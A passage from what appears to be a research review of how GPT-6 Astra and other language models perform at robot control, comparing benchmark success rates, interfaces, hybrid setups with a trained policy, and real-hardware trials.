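In one episode with reversed axes, Astra moved toward the scissors, and the wrist camera then showed the near edge of the table. Astra wrote that it had confused forward and back, changed its later targets and picked up the scissors on its 19th call. The tool description listed the reversed limits for each coordinate, which may have helped it identify the mistake.

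These traces are good evidence that Astra sometimes uses the result of one action to correct the next, which is part of interactive decision-making. They don't show that it does this better than a trained policy, because no trained policy was tested under the same disturbances.

### More steps and better tools

Cai and colleagues gave Astra up to ten times RoboDojo's normal number of steps, along with its notes from the demonstrations. It succeeded in 81.9% of episodes. The extra steps alone roughly tripled the success rate, because Astra often detected a failed grasp and tried again. Extra steps helped less on tasks where a mistake, such as spilling a liquid, was permanent. They also helped little on long navigation tasks, in which Astra lost track of its plan.

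The simulator pauses while the model runs, so the additional attempts take no simulated time. At the normal limit, an episode contains between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement and takes an average of 55 minutes to compute. With the longer limit, it takes more than three hours.

Astra also did better when it could write programs. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave it a small library of geometric functions and let it combine them in Python. A program can check whether a grasp worked and try again without another call to the model. When Astra dropped a pot in one test, it fitted a plane to the lid to work out how to turn the pot upright. On RoboDojo, this approach succeeded in 51.6% of episodes, 2.3 times the rate for direct control. It used no trained policy, no demonstrations and only the cameras that every other entry uses.

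That comparison changes both the available functions and the way Astra calls them. Si and colleagues tested the effect of the calling method alone on 700 task instances from other benchmarks, giving both versions of Astra the same functions, including trained policies. Astra succeeded in 71.7% of cases when it wrote programs and 63.1% when it called one function at a time. On the tasks that both versions solved, the version that wrote programs also used 65% fewer input tokens. The gain on RoboDojo was larger, so much of it probably came from the geometric functions.

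Other researchers also found that spatial information helps. Zhou and colleagues raised Astra's success rate on four tasks from 48% to 60% by adding the position and optical properties of each camera, and to 68% by adding a depth map. Dong and colleagues' system, VIA, lets a model move a virtual gripper and inspect the result before sending the real command. On six simulated tasks, VIA raised the success rate of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 25% to 73%.

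### Sharing control with a trained policy

Alternatively, a trained policy can propose the movements. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) combines Astra with π0.5. The policy proposes the next 50 steps, and Astra either accepts the first few or replaces them with a short correction.

On ten RoboDojo tasks, the combination succeeded in 24 of 50 trials and Astra alone in 13. Published results for π0.5 on the same mix of tasks correspond to about eight successes in 50 trials. Astra wrote or corrected only 14% of the combination's steps. The combination was much better at folding clothes and building towers, while Astra alone was better at sorting objects by category.

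The result was different on ten tasks from RoboLab, a benchmark in which a single robot arm mostly picks things up and puts them in the right place. Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, the combination in 46, π0.5 in 18 and the world-action model DreamZero in 17. The Galbot Team suggest that π0.5 helps when its training fits the task. The version used on RoboDojo had learned from demonstrations of that benchmark's tasks, but RoboLab provides none, so Astra may have spent its turns correcting bad suggestions from π0.5.

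The two models also worked better together when Astra checked π0.5's movements than when it only set subgoals. Cai and colleagues first had Astra set subgoals and π0.5 carry them out unchecked, which is close to the traditional division between a planner and a controller. This succeeded in 5.8% of RoboDojo episodes, compared with 6.9% for π0.5 alone and 15.6% for Astra alone in the same set-up. The rate rose to 25.8% when Astra reviewed the proposed movements, four at a time, before the robot made them. Adding notes from demonstrations raised it to 54.2% but used about seven times as many tokens.

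### Why the rankings change

All the results in this table are for GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo:

| What Astra had | Reported by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One set of gripper targets at a time, with written recipes | Zhang and colleagues | 22.5% |
| Demonstrations and camera data | Zhou and colleagues | 26.9% |
| Demonstrations and proposals from π0.5 (leaderboard entry) | Cai and colleagues | 49.2% |
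| Programs with geometric functions | Si and colleagues | 51.6% |
| Demonstrations and up to ten times as many steps | Cai and colleagues | 81.9% |

The weights are the same in every row, so a leaderboard position describes a whole system, not just a model. Even the form of the commands affects the success rate. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Astra succeeded in 18.1% of episodes when it specified a direction and a distance, 15.6% when it gave a target position for the gripper, and 9.7% when it set the joint angles.

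Changes like these can change which of two models performs better. Dong and colleagues cite a comparison in which Gemini 3.7 Flash, working from images alone, succeeded 78% of the time and Astra 61%. Fixed skills can also help a model that can't produce the movements itself but hinder one that can. In another test they describe, limiting the models to a library of stored skills raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 11% to 63% and lowered Astra's from 92% to 61%.

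The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Astra did almost perfectly on the Galbot Team's ten RoboLab tasks, whereas Cai and colleagues found only moderate success on RoboLab. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of trials on tasks designed by Zhou and colleagues, which are easy to understand but require the robot to move and rotate an object along a narrow path. Benchmarks that mostly test whether the robot picks the right object will favour language models, while those that test contact and alignment will favour policies trained on similar movements.

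### Tests on real robots

Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on physical robots after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe or unreasonable commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. They kept recordings of 33 trials on 12 tasks, and only one trial was a complete success. Because they selected these trials around the stop, one in 33 is not a reliable success rate.

Two completed evaluations had mixed results. Cai and colleagues ran Astra on eight kinds of robot, including single arms, robotic hands and a humanoid, without demonstrations or training for any of them. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, which were spread across three robots. Zhou and colleagues measured an overall success rate of 40% on real hardware.

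SpatialHarness, a system developed by Dong and colleagues, raised Astra's success rate at real plug insertion from 27% to 67%. It keeps a simulated copy of the scene in sync with the real one and lets Astra view the copy from any angle.

The extra steps that worked well in simulation are much harder to use on a real robot. When a gripper presses too hard on the table, the robot's safety system usually ends the trial. Motors overheat during long attempts, and a dropped object may roll out of reach. On the humanoid, Astra's reasoning took up about 90% of each run, and one attempt to pick something up took more than an hour.

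*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including several newer than Astra, on a physical two-armed robot. Each model had 20 trials on each of six RoboDojo tasks, with at most 40 actions per trial. A safety check limited how far an arm could move at once. The strongest models scored 45–48% on a scale that gives partial credit, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly tied for first. Complete successes were relatively rare.

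The stronger models coped better with the imperfections of real hardware. To lift a bowl, the gripper has to pinch its thin wall, which gives about the same sensor reading as closing on nothing. The five stronger models usually lifted the bowl a little to check that they had it, and each stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials. The other four often let go of bowls they were already holding, and none succeeded in more than 25% of trials.

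Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. Over about two months, the fastest rate rose from 12 to 54 completed subtasks per hour, and the lowest cost fell from $2.36 to $0.38 per subtask. This doubling can't continue for long because a score of 48% can double only once. No single model was best on all three measures. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score but was the slowest, at seven subtasks per hour. GPT-6 Astra graded all the trials from video, including its own, which could have affected the order of the leading models.

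### Whether the 2024 distinction has held

Astra is a language model that handles physical tasks, so the kind of task no longer separates LLM-based agents from foundation agents. Astra is still an LLM-based agent because a language model makes its decisions, but it can also be a foundation agent. On one reading, a general-purpose model has become the foundation agent.

Astra uses text and images as its unified representation, and text conveys more information than Liu and colleagues expected. When Zhou and colleagues added touch sensors to five simulated tasks, Astra's success rate rose from 14% to 30% with images of the sensor readings, and to 50% with the forces written as numbers.

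Tool calls also work as a unified policy interface. To control a new robot, a VLA usually needs recordings from it, while Astra needs software that carries out its commands and a written description of the robot. The software can be simple. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it only planned paths and calculated joint angles, and it needed no training.

Astra can also write a fast controller for itself. Zhang and colleagues had it program two simulated hands to play the piano, which required updating 45 joint commands 20 times per second. After 33 practice and test runs, its program played a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" slightly more accurately than a recorded performance by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. It did much worse on a Chopin nocturne.

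The other interpretation is that text and tool calls are only an interface, and a robot still needs fast, trained control beneath them. Astra's low scores on precision support this, as do the gains from adding π0.5. With robotic hands, the Galbot Team's combined system scored 62 out of 100, compared with 44 for π0.5 alone and 17 for Astra alone. Walking was even harder for Astra, which failed in all five attempts to get a simulated humanoid to the end of an obstacle course. A 30-second run took 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. On another humanoid benchmark, where trained controllers handled the body's movements, Astra beat the published reinforcement-learning results on 13 of 30 tasks.

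The delay also matters for decisions that need little skill. In a simulated apartment where the clock kept running, Cai and colleagues had Astra watch an egg cook. It correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner stayed on for another 90 seconds and the egg charred.

The first reading fits slow work with rigid objects on a table, and the second fits walking, finger control and anything that moves while the model is computing its next action. The useful division is therefore between slow and fast control, as Fan suggested in 2024. One agent can include both, since Liu and colleagues' definition allows an agent to consist of several models, so needing a trained controller is no reason to keep the two categories apart. The categories have merged at the level where the agent interprets the task and chooses what to do.

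The implications for training foundation agents depend on whether the models' general training included robot data, which the developers have not made public. Zhang and colleagues ruled out fine-tuning for their evaluation, but Dong and colleagues point out that robot data may already have been part of that general training. If it was, Astra may be closer to a very large VLA, and its success would support the 2024 plan to pretrain on trajectories. If it was not, knowledge from text, images and software work transfers to robots much better than most researchers expected. The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra fits either explanation. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also reached similar scores on Leet and colleagues' robot within about two months, but this fits both explanations too, since all three companies could have added robot data or improved spatial reasoning in general.
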